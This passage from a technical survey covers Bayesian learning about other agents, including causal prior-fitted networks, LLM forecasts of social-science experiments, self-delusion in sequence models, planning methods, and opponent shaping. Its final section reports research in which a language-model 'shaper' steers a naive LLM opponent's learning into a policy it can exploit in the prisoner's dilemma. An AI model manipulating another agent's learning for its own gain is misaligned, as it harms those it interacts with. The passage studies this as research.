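Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, did this with a prior-data fitted network, which learns Bayesian prediction from synthetic datasets. Their training program draws a structural causal model, a set of variables each computed from its causes plus random noise. It generates a table of observations in which the model's own mechanisms set the treatment, then intervenes to set the treatment to 0 or 1 and generates new outcomes. The network receives the table, a new case's characteristics before treatment and the chosen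 treatment, and predicts the outcome. The program repeats this for millions of causal models. The finished network has 7.3 million parameters, took 48 hours to train on one graphics card, and can make predictions from a new table without further training.

A table of past encounters at a junction would fit this format. Each row would record how fast the oncoming car was going, whether the waiting driver edged forward and whether the other car yielded. The network would predict P(yield | do(edge forward)) from these rows without being given the causal relationships between these variables.

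Robertson and colleagues prove that this training brings the network as close as possible, on average over the prior, to the true distribution of outcomes under intervention. They stress that the network still can't estimate every causal effect, because two causal models can produce identical tables but imply different effects. Suppose that in one model edging forward raises the share of drivers who yield by 40 percentage points, in the other it makes no difference, and the prior favors the first by three to one. The best forecast of the effect is then 30 percentage points, and more rows won't change it. The network's predictions can only reflect the uncertainty. They did so in the experiments, and were slightly underconfident when the data could determine the effect.

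On six kinds of causal structure and more than 1,000 synthetic datasets, the network performed about as well as methods that were given the true causal graph. It did significantly better than ordinary regressions and common methods for estimating causal effects. The tests, like the training, used synthetic data, except for two real datasets whose causal structure researchers broadly agree on.

Later networks of this kind differ mainly in which causal structures their priors allow, according to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026). The paper also argues that earlier training wasted information. A simulator can generate what would happen to the same person with and without treatment, but earlier networks were trained on only one of these outcomes, so their estimates of the difference include the noise in both. The new method trains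 on both together. *DCD-PFN* (2026) criticizes networks such as Do-PFN for predicting the effects of interventions as a black box, and trains a network to recover the causal structure itself. None of this work deals with an opponent who reacts over many rounds. It treats the rows of a table as separate cases, but each move in a repeated game depends on the last.

### Language models as predictors of people

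When the other agent is a person, a learner can also draw on a language model, whose training text includes much about how people react. Randomized experiments are a good test of the model's forecasts. Because treatments are assigned at random, the difference between the groups measures the effect of the intervention, and the forecast can be checked against it.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They described a hypothetical respondent to GPT-4, showed it the message and the survey question from the experiment, and asked how this person would answer. To predict each effect, they compared the average simulated answers with and without the message. The predicted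 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

GPT-4's training data might have included the published results, so the researchers checked its predictions for studies that had not been published when that data ended. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, the version they published in 2026, reports that the correlation stayed high for those studies. It was lower for 15 "megastudies", which each test many treatments at once, but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. In a commentary on the results, the economist Steve Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

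A high correlation shows that the model ranks treatments well, but a model that doubled every effect would still have a correlation of 1. GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice the real ones. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) compared its predictions with a forecast of zero effect for every treatment. For the 156 comparisons that the original researchers had formed hypotheses about, GPT-4's mean squared error was only 10% lower than that of the zero forecast. Rescaling the predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies increased the reduction to 66%. A learner could use the same correction, but it would need some real human responses to estimate the factor.

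Shao and colleagues also counted how often GPT-4 came within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. GPT-4 passed this test on 58 of the 156 comparisons, but the forecast of zero also passed on 42 of those because the human effect was small. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 had detected something real about the treatments. They are among the 84 comparisons on which the forecast of zero failed, and a simulation that ignored the treatment would be expected to pass only 1.58 of those 84 by chance.

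Newer models don't necessarily exaggerate how much people respond. Shao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model, on two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. The information changed people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, but changed the model's simulated beliefs by only 0.065. Applying the correction that halves GPT-4's predictions would make its predictions less accurate here.

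Other tests found problems that rescaling cannot fix. Cui, Li and Zhou, in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. In 71.6% of the cases where the original study found no significant effect, GPT-4 produced one. The weakness on interactions matters for a learner that has to predict how someone's response depends on the situation.

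People's survey answers may also differ from their behavior. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) uses an experiment that tested 11 interventions to change climate beliefs or behavior on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small language models simulated every participant. Their errors in predicting individual answers were only 7% larger than those of two regressions fitted to human data, but their errors in predicting the effects of these interventions were about twice as large. Both kinds of error were larger for environmental action than for belief or support for policies.

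Li and Ji trace part of the problem to how the models link attitudes and actions. Belief and action had a correlation of 0.11 among the human participants but 0.39 in one model's simulated answers. The models seem to have inferred what people would do partly from what they would believe. Prompting the models with examples from similar people made their individual answers more accurate, but it made the effect estimates worse in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome, so individual accuracy was a poor guide to choosing a prompt. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points on a 100-point scale.

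*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, trained language models on 2.9 million human responses from 210 experiments, which is a large-scale example of learning a prior from earlier encounters. The strongest model's predictions for studies outside its training data moved 36% closer to the distribution of human responses. But Li and Ji found that closer answers don't guarantee more accurate predictions of effects, which is a reason for caution about training on human answers.

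The closest test to the repeated game is in *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025). Manning and Horton generated 883,320 new games and built simulated players from a language model, written instructions based on theory, and human data from a few related games. In 1,500 of the new games, these players predicted people's first moves better, on average, than game-theoretic equilibria, an unmodified language model, or a model in which players reason to different depths. A prior has to predict first moves before there is anything to observe, but these moves don't show how people respond to the other player.

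Past experiments can also serve as a prior without a language model. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites an analysis of 47 combinations of intervention and outcome that predicted each study's result from the other studies of the same combination. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations. This approach uses the same hierarchical model, with studies in place of agents, and provides a baseline for evaluating language models wherever earlier trials exist.

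### Agents from outside the training population

Each of these priors reflects some population, simulated or real, and the agent the learner meets may not belong to it. When Rabinowitz and colleagues tested their networks on species other than the one each had trained on, the forecasts got worse. By the Dirichlet formula, a network trained only on the most predictable species should, after seeing one action, assign a probability of 0.96 to the agent repeating it. If the agent comes from the most erratic species, the correct probability is 0.25.

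Exact Bayesian learning corrects this kind of error as long as the prior gives some probability to every behavior. A learner that expects the polarized population described at the start of this section will be too confident after one forgiven defection. But if the player ends up forgiving five of ten defections, the learner's forecast returns to 0.50.

A network may not recover so well, because it trained only on histories that its training population could produce. In the game of Chicken, MeLIBA's three training opponents always drove straight in the round after the learner drove straight. Suppose the learner meets a driver who always swerves. At first, he looks like the training opponent that swerves after a single swerve by the learner. Then the learner drives straight, and he swerves again in the next round, which none of the training opponents would have done. The best reply is now to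 drive straight every time and collect 8 points a round, but the policy never trained on this history, and Zintgraf and colleagues didn't test such cases.

Training on a wider population reduces the risk, and training against a mixed pool of co-players extends the idea to agents that learn. However, broader training makes the network slower to recognize each agent. If half of the training agents come from the most predictable species and half from the most erratic, the best estimate after one action of the probability that an agent will repeat it is 0.61. A network trained only on the predictable species would already predict 0.96 for an agent of that species.

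With language models, it is harder to know who belongs to the training population. Bickley warns that simulated respondents may be least reliable for marginalized communities, new issues and people who seldom appear in online data. In the experiment with 62 countries, the accuracy of a model's individual answers for a country was a poor guide to how well it predicted effects there. For GPT-4o-mini, only Chile, China and Portugal were among both the ten countries with the most accurate individual answers and the ten with the most accurate predicted effects.

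## Updating the models, predicting an intervention and choosing an action

Whether the prior comes from an expert's list, from earlier opponents or from a trained network, the learner revises it in the same way once the interaction starts. Let a_k be the learner's action in round k, and o_k what it observes in that round. In the repeated game, o_k is the other player's move. After t rounds, Bayes' rule gives each model m the posterior probability

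P(m | history) ∝ P(m) × P(o_1 | m, a_1) × P(o_2 | m, a_1, o_1, a_2) × … × P(o_t | m, a_1, o_1, …, a_t).

The sign ∝ means the learner calculates the right-hand side for every model and then scales the results so they add up to 1. Each observation contributes one factor, the probability that the model assigned to that observation.

### Why the learner's own actions are not evidence

The learner's actions appear in this formula only as conditions. A defection affects how probable each reply is, but the formula has no factor for the probability of the defection itself. The full probability of the history would include such a factor, P(a_k | m, earlier history), for every action. Each of these factors has the same value under every model, because the learner does not know which model is true and chose a_k from the history alone, perhaps with a coin flip. The factors therefore cancel when the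 learner scales the results to sum to 1.

*Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) reaches the same formula by treating each past action as an intervention, which gives the chosen action a probability of 1 under every model. Ortega and Braun write that an agent can be surprised by its observations and learn from them, but cannot be surprised by its own choices.

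*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, an earlier paper by Ortega and Braun (2008), illustrates the point with a statistician who fits a model to one data point and uses it to simulate a second. She would not update the model on the simulated number, because the number came from the model. But if the source of the data receives her number and then produces a third data point that depends on it, she needs her number to work out how likely the third point was, although the number is still not evidence by itself.

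*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) states that a software agent's action counts as an intervention only if the agent's own control signal sets it, independently of its usual causes. A language model that runs code or writes to a database can meet this condition. Rephrasing a question to itself does not meet it, because the process the model is reasoning about then also carries out the supposed intervention. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and argue that an agent should treat its own choices as evidence about other agents that reason as it does.

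### Delusions in sequence models

Most reinforcement-learning programs apply the formula correctly because they never assign probabilities to their own actions. The problem arises with sequence models, such as language models, which learn to predict everything in a record, including the actions of whoever produced it. A developer can turn such a model into an agent by letting it carry out the actions it predicts.

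*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with two boxes to show how a model can mispredict the result of its own action. One box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert, without being told where the prize was, correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 1/2. The location of the prize confounds the records because it determined both the expert's choice and what he found.

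The same error can occur in the repeated game. Suppose a sequence model trains on games played by an expert who could already tell the two types of player apart, and who defected nine times in ten against unconditional players and one time in ten against responsive ones. When the model defects against a stranger, it treats its own defection as evidence that the stranger is unconditional. Its probability for that type rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and it forecasts cooperation in the next round with probability 0.82, when the correct forecast is 0.5. If the stranger retaliates, the probability that the stranger is responsive should rise to 0.9, but it only returns to 0.5 because the model had lowered it to 0.1 after defecting. Even if a responsive player retaliated every time, the model would never end a round with a probability above 0.5 that the player is responsive.

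Ortega and colleagues also tried a gambling problem with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model represents the play of an expert who pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the model counts its own pulls as evidence, each pull favors that lever over any other by six to one, while a failure to pay counts against it by only three to one. The model therefore becomes more confident in a lever each time it pulls it, even if the lever never pays, and can get stuck on a wrong one. In three runs of twenty rounds, this model settled on a wrong lever twice, while a model that treated its pulls as interventions found the best lever every time. Three runs are too few to be more than an illustration.

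*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper without knowing who wrote it. In its training data, people who named an author usually knew the answer, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence and repeat the name with more confidence. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a related failure in cars that learn to drive by imitation. In the recordings they learn from, the dashboard brake light is on while the driver brakes for a hazard. The imitator learns to brake whenever the light is on, even if its own braking switched it on.

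A larger model trained on more of the same records would make the same mistakes, because its forecasts are correct for the expert. Ortega and colleagues point out that the error disappears if there is no hidden common cause, and is small if the observations soon reveal the hidden fact. A model given the opponent's type at the start has nothing to infer from its own moves. The risk of error is greatest in short encounters with strangers, where the replies provide little evidence of the opponent's type.

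### Teaching a model to treat its actions as interventions

A learner with separate models of the types and of the expert's behavior can fix this by leaving out the factors for its own actions. A network that has only learned to predict the next item in a record needs different training, because the factors are not separate inside it and so cannot be left out.

Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which an expert who knows the hidden fact accompanies the network during training. At each step, the network predicts the expert's action and then acts. The expert says what he would have done in that position, and the loss depends on the probability the network gave to his answer. The network's own actions carry no information about the hidden fact, so it learns not to infer anything from them. But this method requires an expert who can answer during training. Recordings are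 not enough, because once the network departs from the recorded action, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

Douglas and colleagues instead retrain the model on its own interactions, which requires no expert. When the model picks boxes at random and records what it finds, half of its choices lead to the frog, and the retrained model learns to predict this. They prove that repeated retraining removes the delusions in their formal setting, and it reduced them in simple games with synthetic data. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on its own text will only confirm its delusions. The two claims are compatible because the boxes supply outcomes that contradict the model's predictions, while text the model wrote by itself only reflects those predictions.

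### The forecast for an action

To predict the result of an action, the learner uses the same posterior-weighted average that the networks in the previous section approximate:

P(o | history, do(a)) = Σ P(m | history) × P(o | m, history, a),

summed over all models m. In the repeated game, o is the other player's move in the following round.

| What the learner has seen | Probability of the responsive model | Forecast of cooperation after cooperating | Forecast of cooperation after defecting |
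|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Ten rounds in which it always cooperated | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| One defection, answered by cooperation | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| One defection, answered by defection | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Two defections, both answered by defection | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Ten rounds of cooperation leave the responsive model's probability at 0.5, but a single retaliation raises it to 0.9. The predicted probability that the other agent cooperates after a defection is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

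The initial forecast of 0.5 is the average of the two models' forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, so the learner can't treat the other player's responses in successive rounds as independent. If it did, it would expect cooperation after both of two defections only a quarter of the time. The correct probability is 0.41, the average of 0.1 × 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.9, because a player who forgives once is probably one who usually forgives. A plan that covers several rounds therefore has to account for how the learner's beliefs will change along the way.

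In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) use the same kind of update for an agent that is unsure which causal model of the world is true. Each piece of evidence consists of an intervention and what the agent observed after it. If their agent observes something that every model it believes in rules out, it updates a further set of beliefs held in reserve for that surprise.

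### Deciding whether to test the other player

Suppose the learner cooperated in the last round and is considering a test, in which it defects once and then returns to cooperation. Its expected reward over the two rounds depends on the other player's type:

| | Cooperate twice | Defect, then cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Against a responsive player | 2.7 + 2.7 = 5.4 | 4.6 + 0.3 = 4.9 |
| Against an unconditional player | 2.7 + 2.7 = 5.4 | 4.6 + 2.7 = 7.3 |

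Against a responsive player, the test reduces the learner's total payoff by 0.5, provided the defection does no lasting damage. If the other player is unconditional, the learner can defect in every later round and earn 4.6 instead of 2.7, a gain of 1.9 per round. Steady defection against a responsive player would earn only 1.4 per round.

If the two types are equally likely, the test gains 0.7 on average over the two rounds, so the learner should defect even if it has no use for the information. But if the learner starts out 90% sure that the player is responsive, the test loses 0.26 on average and is worthwhile only if the learner can use what it finds out.

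The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward under the prior, counting what the learner will find out on the way. Let b be the probability of the responsive model, s the learner's last move and n the number of rounds left. The value of the best plan is

V_n(s, b) = max over a of Σ P(o | s, b) × [r(a, o) + V_(n−1)(a, b′)],

where the sum is over the other player's possible moves o, r(a, o) is the reward, b′ is the posterior after seeing o, and V_0 is zero. The equation of Hoang and Low has the same form but allows for changes in the physical state. It is for interactions without a fixed end, so it also multiplies future value by a discount factor below 1.

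The equation accounts for the value of information through b′. When an action will reveal the other player's type, the learner can use its updated beliefs to earn more reward later, and the equation includes that reward without a separate bonus for exploring. According to Zintgraf and colleagues, a Bayes-optimal agent gathers information about others if and only if it expects this to increase its reward in the time available.

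The learner solves the equation backwards from the last round, when it should always defect. If it is 90% sure that the player is responsive and has five rounds left, the best plan is to cooperate until the last round, for an expected total of 15.4. With six rounds left, it should test the player at once by defecting. The player has an 18% chance of cooperating in reply, which would bring the odds that it is responsive back to even. The four rounds after the test are worth 14.45 at even odds, compared with 12.7 if the player retaliates. The information is worth 0.18 × 1.75, or about 0.32, slightly more than the 0.26 in expected payoff that the test gives up. With five rounds left, the information would be worth only 0.13.

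If the learner thinks the other player is equally likely to be responsive or unconditional, its best plan in a six-round game is to defect twice before reconsidering. It has to choose its second move before it sees the reply to the first. A second defection lowers the learner's payoff by 1.3 if the other player is responsive and raises it by 1.9 if the other player is unconditional.

A Bayes-optimal learner can therefore remain wrong. In the five-round game, the 90% sure learner never sees how an unconditional player replies to a defection, and it earns 15.4 when it could have earned 23. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the best action given the agent's beliefs produces only observations that those beliefs can explain. They imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises each day as the tribe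 expects, and because the tribe never skips the ritual, it never observes that the sun would rise anyway.

### Why exact planning becomes intractable

The small game is easy to solve because one number, b, summarizes everything the learner knows about the other player. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) gives two reasons why exact planning is usually intractable. The planner has to find the best action for every possible belief, and the beliefs form a continuous or unbounded set. It also has to average over the posterior to compute the probability of each next observation, and for most rich models that average has no simple formula.

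The number of possible plans also grows very quickly, because a plan has to specify a move after every sequence of replies. Starting from a given situation in the repeated game, there are 2 plans for one round, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than 2 billion for five. If the planner instead goes through the possible histories one at a time, there are still 4,096 of them for six rounds and about a trillion for twenty.

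### Planning for a sample of beliefs

In Hoang and Low's method, the value of each plan depends on the other agent's type. With two rounds left after a cooperation, the learner can cooperate and then defect, which earns 7.3 on average against either type. Defecting twice earns 9.2 − 3.2b, which is better only when b is below 0.59. No other plan is ever the best for these two rounds, so an exact planner can discard the rest.

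With more rounds and richer models, finding all the plans worth keeping takes too long. Point-based planning saves time by calculating the best plan only for a sample of beliefs the learner might reach. Hoang and Low also approximate the value of each plan with a fixed number of simpler functions, because an exact formula would get longer with every step.

The method loses accuracy when the learner's belief is far from the sample. Suppose the sample contains only b = 0.1 and b = 0.5. Defecting twice is best at both points, so the planner keeps only that plan. If the other player then retaliates and b rises to 0.9, the learner defects twice and earns 6.3 on average, although the discarded plan would have earned 7.3.

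### Acting on one sampled model

In posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, the learner draws one model at random from the posterior, takes the action that would be best if that model were true, and updates on the result. It does not plan for how its beliefs might change. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for testing two drugs on patients. In the repeated game, before the last round, a learner that is 90% sure the player is responsive cooperates with probability 90% and otherwise defects.

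The table compares this method with other policies over six rounds, when the two types are equally likely and the learner has just cooperated.

| Policy | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Cooperate until the last round, then defect | 18.1 |
| Always defect | 19.6 |
| Posterior sampling, with a new draw each round | 20.4 |
| Bayes-optimal policy | 21.6 |
| Best policy if someone reveals the type in advance | 22.9 |

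Posterior sampling does better than either fixed policy because it learns, but it does not calculate whether a test is worth the payoff lost by running it. It sometimes cooperates when defecting would be more informative, and sometimes tests when too few rounds remain to use the result.

Drawing a new model at every step can also prevent the learner from carrying out a plan. Guez and colleagues describe a learner that starts in the middle of a corridor and doesn't know which end has a reward. A Bayes-optimal learner picks a direction and keeps going. Posterior sampling in effect picks a random direction at each step, so if each end is 10 steps away, it takes 100 steps on average to reach one. Drawing a model less often solves this problem, but the learner then reacts more slowly to new evidence.

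Posterior sampling also ignores the risk that the sampled model is wrong. Guez and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, just over half of them edible. Eating an edible mushroom earned 5 points, eating a poisonous one lost 15, and ignoring a mushroom earned nothing, so eating one is worthwhile for its immediate reward only if it is at least 75% likely to be edible. If a mushroom is 60% likely to be edible, posterior sampling would still eat it about 60% of the time, because the mushroom is edible in about 60% of the models it samples. Similarly, if a driver using posterior sampling at a junction were 80% sure that an oncoming car would yield, they would pull out in front of it 80% of the time.

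A planner that looked ahead earned a positive total on the mushroom task even when it started with no examples. Posterior sampling did worse with the same prior. It improved a lot when given labelled examples at the start, but still did worse than the planner with the same examples. Guez and colleagues suspect that excessive optimism explains the difference.

Ortega and Braun argue that posterior sampling is more than a shortcut, because planning for the best expected reward commits the agent to a complete policy before there is any evidence that its prior is adequate. They call this a very risky bet. The mushroom experiment is some evidence against this argument, since the planner did better even though the prior did not match how the data were generated. But it was one dataset, and the prior was flexible enough to adapt. A prior that leaves out the other agent's true type could mislead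 a planner more seriously.

### Simulating the future

A third approach is to simulate many possible futures. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP). Each simulation draws one model from the current posterior and uses it to generate every reply in that simulation. A search tree stores the average result of each action after each simulated history. Where the tree ends, the planner roughly estimates the remaining reward with a rollout, in which a simple policy plays on for a while.

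This method also draws models at random, but it averages over many draws before it acts, and its choices within the tree can depend only on the simulated history. The search produces the right beliefs without applying Bayes' rule at each step. Suppose 1,000 simulations begin with a defection, 500 with each model. About 450 responsive players and 50 unconditional ones then defect in reply. About 90% of the simulations that reach this point therefore use the responsive model, which matches the posterior from Bayes' rule.

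The planner divides its time between promising actions and neglected ones. After N simulations have reached a point in the tree, n of which tried a certain action, it gives that action a score of

average total reward + c√(log N / n),

and tries the action with the highest score next. The constant c determines how much it favors actions it has seldom tried. With unlimited simulations, the choice converges to the Bayes-optimal one. BAMCP had the highest average score on all four standard problems that Guez and colleagues tried. On a 10 × 10 grid, for example, it scored 32.7, and the next best method scored 21.8. None of these problems involved another agent. It also worked on a grid of infinite size. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the limit on the method is planning time, not the number of states.

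A planner that runs a limited number of simulations cannot guarantee how good its choice will be. In the six-round game where the learner is 90% sure that the player is responsive, the test is better than continued cooperation by only 0.055 points, while the total reward in one simulated game typically varies by more than 2 points by chance. The planner would need several thousand simulations of each option to reduce the random error to the size of that difference. Choosing the worse option would matter little here, but a small sample can also miss a rare reply with serious consequences, such as a driver who does not brake.

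A sequence model trained on recorded play can also generate rollouts, but it predicts the learner's future moves as well as the other player's. If it treats the learner's simulated moves as evidence, its rollouts will contain the delusions described above. Douglas and colleagues identify a second error, "predictor-policy incoherence", in which the model predicts that the learner will play as badly as the players in its training data did.

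Their example is a game in which an agent picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. The best first move is a diamond. But random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, so two-thirds of the random players who win started with a heart. A model trained on random players and conditioned on winning will therefore start with a heart two-thirds of the time. In the repeated game, a model trained on players who kept defecting after their first defection would undervalue the test, because it would predict that the learner would keep defecting afterwards.

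Retraining on the model's own play also corrects this error. After the first round of training, the model always follows a first diamond with two more, so it wins every game it starts with a diamond. Each further round of retraining on its winning games doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 at first to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

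## When the other agent is learning too

The responsive and unconditional players never change their rules, however the learner treats them, but many real opponents do. A driver who keeps meeting cars that push in at a junction may become less willing to yield, and a program that trains on its past games will play the next ones differently. A model can fit such an agent's current behavior perfectly and still predict its later behavior badly.

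The repeated game could include a third kind of opponent, a gradual player, which starts out cooperating with probability 0.9. This probability falls by 0.1 for the next round each time the learner defects and rises by 0.1 each time the learner cooperates, staying between 0.1 and 0.9. If the learner defects three times in a row, the gradual player cooperates after all three with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.34. If it does, a learner that has only the two old models, and started from even odds, assigns a probability of more than 99.8% to the player being unconditional, so it keeps defecting. For 11 rounds, this earns more on average than steady cooperation would have. Then it falls behind, because the gradual player now cooperates only one time in ten.

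Switching to the responsive model at that point doesn't help much. That model predicts that one round of cooperation will bring the other player's probability of cooperating back to 0.9, but the gradual player needs eight rounds. A learner with the right model would have defected every other round from the start, and the other player's probability of cooperating would have alternated between 0.9 and 0.8. The learner would have earned 3.5 per round and the other player 1.75, compared with 2.7 and 3.2 under steady cooperation. Researchers call it opponent shaping when a learner chooses its actions for their effect on what another learner learns.

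The gradual player's behaviour changes according to a fixed rule, so the learner can represent it with a response model that depends on the whole history, in this case a finite automaton with nine states. The methods for updating and planning still apply if the prior includes models of how the other agent learns. Including such models is harder when the other agent is a neural network that adjusts thousands of weights, and harder still when it is also modelling the learner.

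### Anticipating the other agent's next learning step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built a forecast of the other agent's learning into the learner's own learning rule, which they call LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be their expected total rewards. A naive learner treats the other agent's policy as fixed and changes its own parameters in the direction that raises its reward fastest:

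Δθ₁ = δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁,

where δ is a small step size. A LOLA learner assumes that the other agent is about to take a naive step of its own, Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, and tries to maximize its reward after that step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

The other agent's step depends on θ₁, because the learner's policy determines which changes would benefit the other agent. Differentiating through that step gives the LOLA rule:

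Δθ₁ = δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The new term multiplies how much the learner would gain from a change in the other agent's policy by how strongly the learner can influence that change. With many parameters, the derivatives become vectors and a matrix. The rule leaves out the dependence of ∂V₁/∂θ₂ on θ₁. Earlier methods predicted the other agent's next step and looked for the best reply to it, but they treated that step as something the learner could not influence.

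A simplified version of the repeated game needs only one parameter for each player. The other player cooperates with probability y in every round. The learner cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 if the other player cooperated in the previous round, and (1 − x)/2 if it defected. At x = 0 the learner flips a coin, and at x = 1 it copies the other player's last move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. When y is 0.5, the learner earns an average of 2.25 per round whatever x is, so a naive learner has no reason to change x. But the slope of the other player's reward with respect to y is 3.5x − 1.5. It is negative if the learner flips a coin and positive if the learner copies. With a step size η of 0.1, one learning step by the other player has these effects:

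| Learner's policy | Other's probability of cooperating, before and after | Learner's reward per round, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip (x = 0) | 0.50 → 0.35 | 2.25 → 1.73 |
| Tit-for-tat (x = 1) | 0.50 → 0.70 | 2.25 → 2.61 |

At x = 0, both derivatives in LOLA's extra term equal 3.5, so the term is positive and the learner starts to reciprocate.

Foerster and colleagues tested the rule on an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. Each policy was five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up defecting and earned an average of −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA learners earned −1.06, and 81% of them played tit-for-tat, compared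 with 21% of the naive learners. When a LOLA learner met a naive one, it earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54, which was still better than naive learners did against each other.

These agents could read each other's parameters and compute exact derivatives. Foerster and colleagues also tried a game in which two neural networks collect red and blue coins, and an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA learners that could read each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from the other agent's moves, the figure dropped to about 60%.

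LOLA's main weakness is its assumption that the other agent learns naively. In Bayesian terms, its prior assigns probability 1 to a single learning rule with a single step size. If both agents use LOLA, both are wrong about each other. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself. LOLA can also push agents away from a stable point where naive learners would have settled, because the extra term in its update may not be zero there.

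An agent could instead assume that its opponent uses LOLA, but if the opponent makes the same assumption, both are wrong again. Foerster and colleagues tested one such higher-order agent, which earned −1.17 against a LOLA learner, less than the −1.04 that a second LOLA learner earned in the same experiment. They found this encouraging because it suggests that agents would gain nothing from making ever deeper assumptions about each other. However, they tested only one game and only learning rules that follow gradients. *LOQA* (2024) lists several attempts to repair LOLA. COLA tries to remove the inconsistency between the two agents' assumptions, and SOS blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

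### Learning to shape over many updates

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. In newer methods, the shaper learns from experience how its opponent changes over many steps, so it doesn't need a formula for the opponent's learning rule. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes two of these methods. In M-FOS (2022), an outer agent chooses a policy for each episode, an inner agent carries it out, and the opponents update their parameters before the next episode. The outer agent's reward covers the whole series of episodes, so it can accept early losses that steer the opponents' learning in a useful direction. Shaper (2024) combines the two agents in one recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes.

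Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, and chose each move by generating a single token. They played five consecutive episodes of 20 rounds each. One player, a naive learner, saw only the last round's moves and updated its parameters after every episode. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of each combination of moves across all episodes so far, and updated only after the fifth. After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table shows the average reward per round, averaged over five training runs for pairs with a shaper and five or ten for pairs without one.

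| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. By the end, the shaper was defecting almost every time while its opponent still cooperated. The opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting, so the shaper had trained it into a much worse policy than naive learners reach by themselves. The shaper cooperated often at first, then reduced its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while and slowly withdrew the rest. Opponents that were less cooperative at the start needed encouragement for longer, but their final rewards were also close to zero.

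The stag hunt shows that shaping can benefit both players. Each earns 4 if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing, so naive learners usually hunted hares instead. When one player was a shaper, both hunted stags. Shaping also led to mutual cooperation in a version of the prisoner's dilemma that gave the shaper an extra reward for it.

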